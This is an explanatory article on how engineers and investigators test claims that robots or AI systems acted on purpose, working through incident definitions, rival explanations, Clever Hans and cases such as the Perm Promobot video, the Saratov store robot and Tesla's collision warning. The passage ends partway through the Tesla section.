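# Reports of robots and AI systems that seem to act on purpose, and how they are investigated

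## What separates a report from a verified incident

Robots and AI systems sometimes do things that nobody asked them to do, and some of these actions look deliberate. People have described machines that shielded a child, hit back at someone or alerted the authorities. Engineers, accident investigators and AI companies investigate these reports with evidence that ranges from a single video of unknown origin to complete records of what the system did and how its developer trained it. Such behaviour is purposive, meaning that it looks aimed at a goal, whether or not the machine represents that goal.

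Suppose a warehouse worker tells a colleague that, during the evening shift, a crate slid off a high shelf, a wheeled transport robot stopped between the worker and the rack, and the crate landed on the robot. The worker is sure that the robot saw the crate coming and got in the way.

So far this is an anecdote, an account of a single event that nobody has checked against independent evidence. It becomes a report once the worker records it with details that someone else could check, such as the time, the aisle, the robot's number and the names of people nearby. A report can still be wrong in every detail. It becomes a verified incident when records or witnesses independent of the worker confirm that the event happened and establish its main facts. Footage from a ceiling camera might do this, or a fresh dent in the robot's casing together with the robot's log, the time-stamped record of what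 it sensed, computed and did. A verified incident becomes an explained incident when someone also establishes its cause, which here means why the robot stopped and why it stopped where it did.

People often skip that last step. Footage of the robot stopping and the crate landing on it would verify the event but not the rescue, since it would look the same if the robot had stopped because of a flat battery. Many viewers would still take it as proof of both. Accident investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again, and answering one of these questions doesn't answer the next.

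### Official definitions start from harm

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets common standards for its mostly wealthy member countries, sorts events along a different line. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be:

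- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, count as hazards.

Both definitions require harm that the AI system causes or might cause. In the warehouse the danger came from the crate, and the robot, if it had any effect, reduced it. An apparent rescue is therefore neither an incident nor a hazard. It could still be classified as one if the investigation found that the robot had jolted the rack, or had stopped because of a malfunction that might injure someone on another day.

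The reporting form that followed has the same slant. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, including severity and type of harm. The severity options run from hazard to disaster, so the warehouse worker would have to tick "other". The steps needed to reproduce the event are optional, although they would be the most useful entry for a claim that a machine acted on purpose. Nobody can use collections built on these definitions to compare how often machines appear to help people with how often they hurt them.

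An entry in a public collection does not mean that anybody has verified the event. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the database, a public archive of news reports and documents, records allegations of harm or near harm and does not rule on every factual claim. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury, so a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, while one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories and uses language models to sort them, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the organisation does not independently verify what they contain. After reviewing more than 750 incidents, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) concluded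 in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that some uncertainty is unavoidable with this material. An event can therefore be listed as an AI incident because of one newspaper article, while a thoroughly verified event that hurt nobody may not be listed at all.

### Eight rival explanations

Before accepting that a robot protected a worker, an investigator lists other possible explanations. One is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot partly or entirely from a distance. The investigator can also do a controlled re-run, which means running the same system many times with one condition changed to see whether the behaviour changes.

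| Explanation | What it would mean in the warehouse | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | The robot stopped for an unrelated reason just as the crate fell | Older logs: how often, and for how long, robots stand at that spot |
| Built-in safety function | A laser scanner cut the drive because the worker came too close | Event record of the safety controller, scanner settings, a test with a dummy |
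| Programmed routine | The planned route included a stop at that junction | Route file and task list, behaviour of other robots at the same place |
| Teleoperation | Someone in a control room saw the camera picture and pressed stop | Record of remote commands, staff roster, interviews |
| Fault | A motor overheated, or the software lost track of the robot's position | Error codes, repair history, inspection of the hardware |
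| Behaviour learned in training | A trained network slows the robot near fast-moving objects | Software version, training data, controlled re-runs |
| Misreading by the witness | The crate hit the robot first, and the impact stopped it | Video and log matched to one clock, separate statements from other witnesses |
| Staging or forgery | Someone dropped the crate deliberately, or fabricated the video | Original video file, visit to the site, physical traces, a matching log |

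People easily underrate coincidence. Suppose the logs show that a robot stands at that spot for six minutes of every hour. If a crate falls there at a random moment, there is a one in ten chance that a robot will be there. Across many warehouses, a few striking coincidences are bound to happen. People pass these on, but they have little reason to mention the crates that fall into empty aisles or the thousands of times robots stop with nothing overhead.

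A built-in safety function looks exactly like a protective act, and in a sense it is one, because an engineer decided, perhaps years earlier, that the machine should stop when a person comes within a set distance. The protective purpose is the engineer's, and the robot could stop without having detected the crate.

Behaviour learned in training is harder to explain because nobody wrote a rule that an investigator could look up. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) addresses this problem for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions with software tools. It describes an incident as the result of a chain of causes. Some lie in the system (training data, learning methods, standing instructions from the developer), some lie in the context (an ambiguous task, a broken tool, a web page with planted instructions), and some are the agent's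 own errors, such as misunderstanding a request. The paper treats each possible cause as a hypothesis and identifies the information that could test it: activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and details of the tools. Public incident databases mostly lack this information because contributions are voluntary and the records can be sensitive.

More than one explanation in the table can apply to the same event. For example, a fault in the scanner may trigger the safety function, and the witness may then get the order of events wrong. Investigators therefore look for the root cause, the earliest factor in the chain whose removal would have prevented the event. They keep an explanation on the list until they can get the record that would test it. From a video alone, an investigator may be able to tell whether the witness misread the scene, but can seldom rule out that someone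 was controlling the machine remotely. The operator (the person or organisation running the machine at the time) usually has the records needed to rule that out.

### Why people see purpose in movement

The warehouse worker is probably sincere. *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) found that a few moving cardboard shapes are enough to give an impression of intention. Three groups of women students watched a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door.

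The first group, of 34, only had to write down what happened. One of them described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. All the others described living beings, nearly always people. Nineteen told a connected story, typically of two men fighting over a woman. Heider and Simmel told the second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as persons, so it proves little that they did. It is still remarkable that 35 of them called the large triangle aggressive, quarrelsome, a bully or something similar.

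The third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied far more, and some roles were reversed, so that the small triangle now hit the large one. Viewers tended to credit the action to whichever shape moved first. They inferred motives from the surroundings. Most who explained why the disc entered the rectangle said that it was hiding or taking shelter, because a fight was going on outside. "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves," Heider and Simmel wrote. In the warehouse, people likewise see a motive for the stop because a crate was falling, though on any other evening nobody would have mentioned it.

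Heider and Simmel had built a fight and a chase into their film, so their viewers may simply have understood it. In contrast, Schulz, Soma and Holthaus (2021) got the material for their case study, *Movement acts in breakdown situations*, by accident. They had asked 38 people to help a wheeled robot called Fetch clear away cups, to compare two ways for the robot to speed up and slow down. The robot kept having navigation problems, and 31 of the participants saw at least one. While the software searched for a path, the robot's head, which holds a depth camera, tilted up and down. If the software found no path within 25 seconds, it turned the robot on the spot and tried again.

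After each round, the participants answered an open question about how the robot had handled the task, and the researchers compared the answers with the logs and videos. When the robot paused because a path calculation was taking too long, participants gave opposite accounts of its state of mind. One wrote that it had "checked surroundings very well before moving back", and another thought it was taking more precautions and so working more safely. Others saw confusion or a loss of control in the same kind of pause, and one wanted to go over and see whether the robot was all right.

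Schulz and colleagues could not tell whether people believed what their words implied or lacked better words for what they had seen. Anyone who takes a witness statement has the same difficulty. It helps to ask the warehouse worker what moved, in which direction and in what order, before asking why it moved.

### Morgan's canon and Clever Hans

Students of animal behaviour faced this problem long before roboticists did. In the late nineteenth century, much of the evidence for animal intelligence consisted of anecdotes from owners and travellers. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan responded with a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one is enough. Morgan's own terrier could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head, and a visitor might well have concluded that the dog understood latches. But Morgan had watched it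 push its head through the railings in one place after another, hit the latch by chance, and gradually drop the movements that did not work. Only someone who knew that history could choose between the two explanations. Morgan later added that the canon allows the higher explanation where independent evidence supports it.

The classic example is the inquiry into Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was convinced he had taught it to calculate. In the summer of 1904 the zoologist Schillings arrived as a sceptic and got correct answers when von Osten was absent. In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, reported that they had found no tricks. By then the feat was verified, but many people concluded that the commission had declared the horse able to think,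 a question it had not considered.

Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst then looked for the cause. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that nobody present knew the sum. The horse got 3 of 31 such trials right, according to Pfungst's account as quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020). It evidently needed someone who knew the answer, so Pfungst next investigated how the answer reached it. In 102 trials with large blinders, the horse answered correctly 89% of the time when it could see the questioner and 6% when it certainly could not (Pfungst, *Clever Hans*, 1911).

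An earlier set of 108 trials nearly led to the wrong conclusion because the blinders were too small. In 39 of them, nobody could tell whether the horse had peeped round the edge, and it got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted these as trials in which the horse could not see. His count had the horse scoring about half right without seeing anyone, which would have led investigators to rule out the correct explanation.

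Pfungst finally saw the signal while watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly, and the horse began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and the horse stopped. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst then worked out what had to be true if these movements were the cause, and every prediction held. The movements accompanied every success, with every successful questioner, and were missing or mistimed in the failures. When questioners suppressed them, the horse failed, and making them deliberately could produce any answer.

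One remaining objection was that the questioner's jerk might follow the horse's last movement instead of preceding it, so two observers with stopwatches timed the questioner and the horse separately. When Pfungst or Schillings asked the questions, the jerk came first in at least 74% of the trials in every series. Von Osten's movements were much smaller, and the figures for him were messier and became convincing only as the observers gained practice.

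Two mistakes in the inquiry are a warning to people who investigate machines. Stumpf admits in his introduction to the book that he had expected faint whispering, if anything. His list of possible explanations left out the true one because he had not believed that a horse could pick up movements too small for a circus manager to notice. Von Osten believed that the horse heard his unspoken thoughts, and he tested this by blocking its hearing. The horse failed in 95% of the trials, as he had predicted, but when Pfungst repeated the test, it answered correctly. Von Osten had run an honest experiment and unknowingly produced the result himself. Psychologists later raised the same worry about apes that had learned to sign.

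The investigator can use the same method in the warehouse, with a dummy and a foam crate, by driving the robot down the aisle many times under four conditions: dummy and falling crate, dummy alone, falling crate alone, and neither. If the robot stops just as often for the dummy alone as for both, the crate had nothing to do with the event. If it stops under all four conditions, the route or a fault is the more likely explanation. The worker's account starts to gain support over the other explanations only if the crate makes a difference. The person scoring the stops should not know which condition was running.

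### When a purposive description predicts best

Morgan's canon can mislead investigators if they take it as a reason never to describe behaviour as goal-directed. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this mistake, the opposite of anthropomorphism, "anthropodenial". But his argument rests on the shared ancestry of humans and other animals, which robots lack. Machines also have no agreed scale of higher and lower faculties, so it is not obvious which explanation of a trained network's behaviour to prefer under the canon.

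The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means working from its material make-up and the laws of nature. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will do what its maker built it to do. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as having beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do what it ought to do given them. Someone playing against a chess computer will do much better by assuming that the program wants to protect its queen than by calculating the machine's voltages, whatever goes on inside it.

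The same is true of a robot with a trained navigation system that is heading for its charger. If someone blocks the aisle, it goes round by the next one, and if that is blocked too, it turns back and tries a third. An investigator can predict all of this from the sentence "It is trying to reach the charger", but not from a list of past motor commands. One who rejects the sentence as unscientific may be surprised when the robot finds a route that nobody had thought to close. Heider and Simmel also saw the use of such descriptions, which connect separate movements to something lasting behind them.

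Philosophers disagree about whether success of this kind shows that the machine really has the goal. An investigator can leave that open and still ask when the intentional stance works. Dennett says it fails when the machine breaks down, and one must then go back to the machine's design or physics. The people who watched Fetch kept to the intentional stance when it no longer worked. Describing the robot as "being careful" gave them no way to foresee that it would spin round, whereas anyone who knew the navigation software could have predicted it to the second. Ezell and colleagues use both kinds of description. They apply mental terms such as "misunderstanding" to the link in the causal chain nearest to the incident, then trace that link back to the system and its context.

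Investigators can therefore keep considering descriptions that give a robot or AI system a purpose, if those descriptions predict something that the rival explanations do not. For example, if the warehouse robot protects people, it should drive towards a dummy under a tipping rack even when it starts from three metres away, whereas if a safety scanner stopped it, it will stay where it is.

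## Robots on video that seemed to save a child or hit back

In July 2017 a short video from the Russian city of Perm spread around the world. In it, a girl climbs on a metal shelf in a lobby, the shelf starts to topple, and a white robot on wheels moves towards it. The girl is unhurt. The robot is a Promobot, which a Perm company of the same name builds to greet people in public places, give directions and show advertisements.

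According to the NZ Herald, the lobby was at Perm Polytechnic University, which had many visitors that day for a graduation ceremony and an open day. The newspaper wrote that the robot appeared to show initiative, and Promobot claimed that it had acted by itself. However, the gadget blog Robotic Gizmos reported that the robot was in "mirror mode", in which it copies the movements of a person in its field of view, and that it was only copying someone when its hand stopped the shelf. If so, the robot did not move because the girl was in danger.

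### Testing the explanations for the Perm rescue

The video is most useful for establishing the order of events, on which the two accounts differ. Robotic Gizmos reports that the robot moved off when the girl started to climb, while the NZ Herald describes it "zooming forward" to stop the shelf from falling. A tall shelf takes perhaps a second or two to go over. BGR's *That Runaway Russian Robot Was Probably A PR Stunt*, an article about a previous episode, estimates that the robots in the company's earlier videos moved at about one mile an hour, or roughly 45 centimetres per second. At that speed, the robot could cover less than a metre while the shelf fell. If it came from further away, it was already moving before the shelf began to fall, and something else had set it off.

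Several ordinary explanations from the earlier list fit a robot that was already moving. It may have been following a route across the lobby, may have lost track of its position, or may have approached the girl as it would any visitor. According to the manual for Promobot's remote-control service (Promobot, 2019), the robot starts an "interaction" when a camera or sensor detects a person. If the 2017 program also moved the robot towards new visitors, it would have approached a child on a shelf just as it would a child on the floor.

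A built-in safety function is a poor explanation for what the video shows. According to the manual, sensors around the robot's body detect obstacles and block movement toward any that are too close. Such a function would have kept the robot away from the shelf. At most it could explain why the robot stopped where it did.

A learned ability to protect people would require much more, because the robot would have had to detect that the shelf was tipping, predict that it would hit the girl, and get its arm to the right place in time. Anyone with the same robot, a shelf and a dummy could test for this ability. The robot should protect the dummy when the shelf tips, and stay where it is when the shelf is bolted to the wall and the dummy is only hanging from it.

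Mirror mode explains the raised arm better than the driving, because copying arm movements would not move the robot across the floor unless the mode also controlled the wheels. A climbing child reaches upwards, so a robot copying the child would raise its arm, as would one copying a bystander who threw up a hand in alarm. A later accident with a different robot shows how deliberate a copied movement can look. Lam (2025), in *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*, describes an engineer in a motion-capture suit practising combat moves with a G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The engineer kicked, and the robot copied him. Because both were facing the same way, its foot hit him in the groin, and when he collapsed in pain, the robot copied that too.

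The suit made the cause clear in that case. But the automated notes in the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) give the cause as a malfunction, a mistake in measuring distance or a technical delay, depending on which news story the software was sorting. A robot that copies a kick can hurt a person standing in the way without any malfunction.

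Teleoperation is the hardest explanation to rule out for the Perm video. The manual describes two levels of it. Under partial control, an operator adds commands while the robot's own programs keep running. Under full control, all of those programs except speech recognition are off, and the robot moves only on command. The operator sees through cameras in the robot's head and torso and drives it with four buttons. One person can look after several robots over an ordinary internet connection. An employee might therefore have seen the girl on a screen and pressed "forward" to save her, or might equally have pressed it as part of a staged scene. The robot would have moved the same way in either case.

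The manual dates from two years after the video, so the robot in the lobby may have had a different system. The service described in the manual timestamps every message, marks the operator's commands differently from phrases the robot produced by itself, and records when someone takes control and when the session ends. With a log like that from the university lobby, an investigator could have found out within minutes whether anybody was controlling the robot when the shelf tipped. Nothing in the manual shows that the service records every press of the driving buttons, so the investigator would also need the commands to the wheel motors and the mirror mode setting, all matched to the video's clock. Promobot has not published any of this.

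### The escape and the Tesla

Promobot had been in the news around the world a year earlier. In June 2016 the company announced that a prototype called IR77 had left its test area in Perm because an engineer forgot to close a gate. It had rolled into a street, run out of battery and stood in the traffic for about 40 minutes. In Digital Trends' *Russian robot escapes from lab, disrupts traffic, causes chaos in the streets*, co-founder Oleg Kivokurtsev mentions a small traffic jam and one call to the police.

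Chris Mills, who wrote the BGR article, suspected a publicity stunt. Some weeks later, in Atlas Obscura's *Is the Internet's Favorite Robot a Fraud?*, Promobot's founder Aleksei Iuzhakov replied to several of the allegations, and some of his replies can be checked.

| Doubt raised by BGR | Iuzhakov's reply | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's screen was on although its battery was supposedly dead | The display and the motor have separate batteries | A look inside the robot |
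| The route had kerbs of an inch or two | The robot can get over kerbs of up to 4 cm | Measuring the kerbs: one inch is 2.5 cm, two inches are 5 cm |
| The photos had no metadata (the camera's record of when and how it took them), while photos in the company's older posts did | The upload removed it | The original files |

The reply about the batteries is plausible. The reply about the kerbs is adequate for a low kerb but not a high one. The reply about the photos does not explain why earlier uploads to the same blog had kept their metadata. Mills had other reasons for doubt. No eyewitness seemed to have uploaded their own video, which is unusual for an event in the middle of a street. The story reached the English-language press through Central European News, an agency that other journalists had accused of selling false stories. The company's own post about the escape ended with an announcement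 of its next model. Mills conceded that none of this proved the escape was staged.

IR77 escaped a second time that summer, and the company told journalists that people all over the world were writing to ask it not to scrap the robot. In August it released a video in which the robot interrupts three people watching the Olympic opening ceremony with a speech about arrogance and wealth. Iuzhakov said his team had loaded the robot with the Old and New Testaments and the works of philosophers who wrote about freedom. Mills doubted this because the company had never before claimed much skill in machine learning. Iuzhakov wrote that the company did not stage any incidents in the lab.

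In January 2019, shortly before the CES technology fair in Las Vegas, Promobot released a video in which a Tesla, allegedly driving itself, knocks over one of its robots at the side of a road. Observers soon noticed that the robot seems to start falling just before the car reaches it, and that a rope seems to lead away from the spot, as The Moscow Times reported, quoting the magazine *Wired*. This is better evidence of staging than anything BGR had in 2016, because it comes from the event itself. A fall that begins before the impact is hard to explain in any other way, though an investigator would want the original file to check that the camera angle or video compression has not distorted the order of events.

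This history is a reason to suspect staging even before examining the Perm video, and to give less weight to the company's account. A story about a robot that protects children is also valuable publicity for a company that sells robots for public places. But a company that arranged a collision in 2019 could still have filmed a real emergency at the university in 2017, and nobody has pointed to a rope in that video.

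### How much a video changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how much the clip favors one explanation over another. The odds after seeing the clip are the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of such a clip if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The numbers below are illustrative.

For simplicity, suppose there are only two explanations: either the robot rescued the girl unprompted or the company staged the scene. Before watching, someone who knows the company's history might put the odds of a rescue at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If the robot really rescued the girl, the probability that a lobby camera would capture something like this clip might be about 0.8. If the company staged the scene, the probability is perhaps 0.9, since a staged rescue is meant to look like a rescue.

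- Likelihood ratio: 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89
- New odds: 1/4 × 0.89 = 0.22, or about 1 to 4.5
- New probability of a rescue: 18%

The clip has lowered the estimate by two percentage points, which makes it weak evidence against what some viewers hoped it would prove. A viewer who trusted the company and started at 50% would end at 47%. Both viewers could rewatch the video many times and still disagree as much as before.

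Now suppose the robot's log turns up and shows automatic mode, no remote session and a command to the wheels just after the shelf began to tip. Such a log might have a probability of 0.9 if the rescue was real and 0.02 if someone had driven the robot for the camera. The likelihood ratio is 45, which raises the sceptic's 20% to 92%.

That assumes nobody could have altered the log. Promobot itself would have supplied it, and a company willing to stage a rescue might also be willing to change the log. If a staged scene would come with a clean log one time in five, the ratio drops to 4.5 and the sceptic ends at only 53%. The risk of tampering is one argument for the ethical black box, a proposed data recorder for robots modelled on the aircraft flight recorder.

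Nobody has verified or disproved the apparent rescue in the video, because there is no log or footage from a second camera, and nobody who examined the robot has published a statement.

### Lucky coincidences in a large fleet

Comparing two explanations was enough to show that the clip is weak evidence, but it left out coincidence, which becomes more likely as the number of robots grows. Unitree alone shipped over 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). The other figures here are illustrative. If each of these robots spent 200 days a year near people, and on each of those days made 100 movements that nobody nearby expected, such as a sudden stop, a step to the side or a swing of the arm, together they would make 5,500 × 200 × 100, or 110 million, unexpected movements a year.

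Almost all of these movements mean nothing to anyone. If one in ten million happens at the right moment and in the right direction to look like help or revenge, there will be about 11 such events a year. If a camera catches half of them, five or six clips a year will seem to show a robot protecting or attacking someone, although no robot did either. People will share nearly all of these clips and no footage of the other movements.

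The guess of one in ten million could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true rate is ten times lower, the expected number of clips falls to 0.55 a year, and the chance of at least one in a given year is still about 42%. But a fleet of only a hundred robots, at the original rates, would produce one apparent rescue or attack every five years and one clip every ten.

The calculation gives the number of coincidences to expect but doesn't show whether a particular clip is one of them. It works best for single, brief movements. When a robot does several things in a row that all seem to serve the same purpose, chance is a poor explanation, and a program or a person at the controls becomes more likely. A case from Russia involved such a sequence.

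### The shop robot in Saratov

On 31 August 2026, Volga Store, an electronics shop in the Russian city of Saratov, posted what looked like footage from its security camera. Mint's *Russian store robot video viral* describes a man shaking hands with an employee and then holding out his hand to a humanoid robot. When the robot does not take it, the man pushes the robot lightly. The robot moves towards him in what looks like a fighting stance, swinging its arms and kicking, and then seems to turn on the employees who try to stop it. One of them finally grabs it from behind, and nobody is hurt.

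The shop operated the robot, so it was in the best position to explain what had happened, but its statement was a joke. *Robot in Russian Store Kicks Back After Being Pushed* (Guevara, 2026) quotes it in English. The shop said that the "tech consultant Syoma" had lost control and tried to attack a shopper, that the cause was "still a mystery", and that Syoma was undergoing an "emotional reset". It added that the shopper had got away with a mild scare "and perhaps a new iPhone". The shop did not clarify whether it was describing a fault, remote control or an advertisement.

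Many commentators suggested that the robot was only trying to keep its balance. Open Magazine's *Push a robot, get a kick?* points out that a humanoid robot has to move its legs quickly when someone pushes it, and that a leg coming forward just after a push looks very much like a kick. This may be true of the first step. But a robot pushed backwards falls backwards, so it has to step backwards to stay upright. It does not need to follow the man, raise its arms and kick several times to recover its balance.

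A fighting routine would explain more of the video. ENTER.CO's *Robot humanoide es empujado por un cliente y parece responder con patadas* notes that Unitree offers remote control and combat routines for its G1, but that nobody has confirmed that Syoma is a G1. Someone could have started such a routine remotely or on the spot. In Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store*, the reporter noticed that an employee seems to touch the robot's back just before the kicks begin, and wondered whether he was pressing a button.

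The same reporter thought the scene was probably staged, but the only real evidence they gave was that a woman behind the desk hardly reacts. This is weak evidence because she might simply not care, as the reporter more or less admitted. Stronger evidence is that the shop regularly uses the robot in comic advertising, including a series called "Syoma goes on a date", according to Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem*. That article also repeats a report that the shop had promised the customer a new smartphone as compensation, which may just be the iPhone joke retold as news.

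Other viewers thought that the whole clip was AI-generated. Staging and forgery require different checks, because a staged scene shows a real robot in a situation somebody has arranged, while a forged one may not involve a robot at all. Forgery is often easier to uncover, by looking for the earliest copy of the video. O'Rourke (2023), in *Are we seeing a machine uprising?*, did this for the fact-checking site PolitiFact with a clip of a factory robot that smashes a conveyor belt and throws a box at a worker. A TikTok user name visible in the picture led to a version from January 2022, more than a year older, on the account of a co-owner of a film company in the US state of Georgia. In the comments, the company had told a viewer that it made the film in the computer animation program Blender.

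The reporter for Tom's Guide traced the Saratov clip in the same way to the shop's own Instagram account. That makes it less likely that a stranger invented the scene, but the shop could still have arranged it. Open Magazine illustrated its story with an AI-generated image. *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине* ("Robot started a fight with people in a Russian shop"; Jin, 2026), published on a Russian technology site, also used one. Anyone who searches for the case later will find these images alongside frames from the video.

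Written descriptions of the clip are not much more reliable. Guevara and Open Magazine describe a man in black pushing the robot. Tom's Guide says the man who pushes it wears a grey polo shirt, and the man in black is the employee who touches the robot's back. Confusing the two men would matter a great deal to an investigator trying to learn whether the employee had started the routine.

There was no official comment when Jin wrote on 3 September, and ENTER.CO reports that there is no public technical explanation. The video shows a man pushing a robot, which then makes movements like punches and kicks. Whether he was really a customer is unknown. The shop could answer most of the remaining questions with the robot's command log and the uncut recording from the minutes before the push.

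The OECD's monitor shows none of this uncertainty. Its entry *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026) is about a conference in Beijing, but a note in it describes a robot store attendant and its "aggressive reaction to a human push". This is evidently the Saratov clip. The software filed it under an unrelated event and recorded the robot's aggression as fact.

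### The kicked remote control in Shaoxing

A week after the Saratov clip, on 7 September 2026, a humanoid robot in the Chinese city of Shaoxing kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand. adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026) reports that the engineer started the robot's program, and a few seconds later the robot made some fast movements, turned towards him and kicked. He dodged another movement, picked up the remote control and walked away. The robot then bent forward in what looked like the bow at the end of a martial arts bout. People on social media said the robot had gone rogue and attacked its engineer, and the kick does look planned, because it took away his means of switching the robot off.

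Press reports give conflicting explanations. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster, reports that the developers, whom it does not name, blamed either a failure in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. Libero's *Robot sferra un calcio a un ingegnere durante un collaudo in Cina* says the robot was running preset sequences of movements, and suggests a wrong response to a command, an error in the balancing software or a mistake in mapping the room. ChinaTechNews's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) says the robot comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and was supposed to be imitating human movements. According to everyeye.it's *Cina, robot fuori controllo*, the engineer, Eren Chen, spread the security-camera video himself.

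The explanation "either the feedback or the sensor" suggests that the developers had not found the cause, and neither fault explains the bow. A preset martial arts sequence would explain both the kick and the bow, without any fault, if the engineer was standing too close when he started it. Imitation seems less likely because the engineer was not kicking anyone, though the robot could have been copying somebody off camera.

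The engineers could tell a preset sequence from an attack by running the same program again with a dummy holding a remote control, putting the dummy in a different place each time. If the foot always goes to the same point in the room, the robot was not aiming at anything. If the kick follows the remote control, some part of the software is tracking it, which would be harder to explain. No one has reported such a test, so the cause remains open.

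A robot following a preset routine can seriously injure someone without aiming at them. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) summarises reports that a Unitree robot giving a martial arts show at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and knocked out four of her teeth. The kick was part of the show, and the girl was within reach. The family and the museum's operator reached a settlement. This event is much better supported than the ones in Perm and Saratov because two parties with opposing interests accepted that it happened.

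### The robot behind a pedestrian in Macau

In March 2026 a woman in Macau was looking at her phone near a housing complex when she noticed a humanoid robot standing right behind her. A video shows her shouting at it and then two police officers leading it away, one with a hand on its shoulder. People online wrote that police had arrested a robot for harassing an elderly woman.

In this case, unlike in the other videos, police officers came to the scene and later gave their own account, so the encounter is verified. The Indian Express, relying on the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the woman was not injured but went to hospital as a precaution. She was later discharged and chose not to take the matter further. The police returned the robot, a small Unitree model, to its operator, a man in his fifties who was nearby, and reminded him to be careful with such machines in public.

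It is unclear whether the robot had followed her. It belonged to an education centre that used it for promotional events, and the centre's head said it was running on a combination of programmed instructions and remote supervision. The pavement was narrow, the woman had stopped to check her phone, and the robot waited behind her because it could not get past. Its lights may have startled her when she turned round.

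This is a good explanation, because a robot walking along a narrow pavement and stopping for obstacles will end up behind anyone who stops in front of it, and will seem to that person to have been following them. But the explanation comes from the one party with a reason to play the event down, and "a combination" does not make clear whether the program or the supervisor made the robot wait. The planned route and the record of remote commands would show which it was. The centre has not published them, and the police had little reason to ask for them after the woman dropped the matter.

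## Cars that braked before a crash the driver had not seen

Carmakers publish descriptions of what their safety functions should do, and many cars record what those functions did, so an apparent rescue by a car is easier to investigate than the Promobot's in Perm. On 27 December 2016 Hans Noordsij, a Tesla owner from the Netherlands, posted a 40-second dashcam video on Twitter. As Fortune (2016) describes it, a rapid beeping starts after eight seconds, then the car in front runs into the back of an SUV, which flips over. The Tesla hits neither. Noordsij wrote that nobody could have predicted the accident but the radar had, and Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot’s new radar technology predicts an accident caught on dashcam* (2016) also presented the warning as a prediction.

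### How radar can detect a vehicle behind another one

Tesla had announced such a function three months earlier. In *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), the company wrote that new software would let the car act on radar data without confirmation from the camera.

A radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes. An echo from 60 metres away takes 0.4 millionths of a second to return. The car in front reflects much of the signal, but some passes underneath it, bounces off the road and reaches the vehicle ahead of it. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) quotes Tesla's explanation that the software recognises these echoes by the pulse's signature and travel time. A radar system can calculate the closing speed from the change in distance between echoes or from the shift in their frequency. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the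 time left before a collision.

Suppose the Tesla and the car in front are both doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 30 metres apart, and the SUV is another 30 metres ahead and has braked to 10 metres per second. The Tesla is not closing on the car in front, so a system that detected only that car would not detect a problem. But the Tesla is closing on the SUV at 20 metres per second and would reach it in 3 seconds, while the car in between would reach it in 1.5 seconds. If the warning sounds at this moment, it comes 1.5 seconds before the other two collide, even though the software has calculated only that the Tesla is approaching something too fast.

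Deciding when to brake is the difficult part, because radar produces many false alarms. Metal reflects radar strongly, and Fortune (2016) reported Tesla's example of a drinks can on the road, whose concave bottom can look like a large, dangerous object. Tesla combined many radar readings into a moving three-dimensional picture and made the car brake harder as the estimated probability of a collision rose. According to Gizmodo Australia, the brakes reach full force only when that probability is about 99.99%. Elon Musk explained in SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot v8 detailed* that if the driver is steering, the car also waits until the last moment to brake, because the driver may be about to swerve.

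### What the video and the car's maker confirm

The video shows that the beeping came before the collision, though press reports of the interval range from one second to nearly two. Tesla confirmed that the sound was its Forward Collision Warning, which only warns the driver. A separate function, automatic emergency braking, applies the brakes. Engadget (2016) confused the two and wrote that the warning system started braking.

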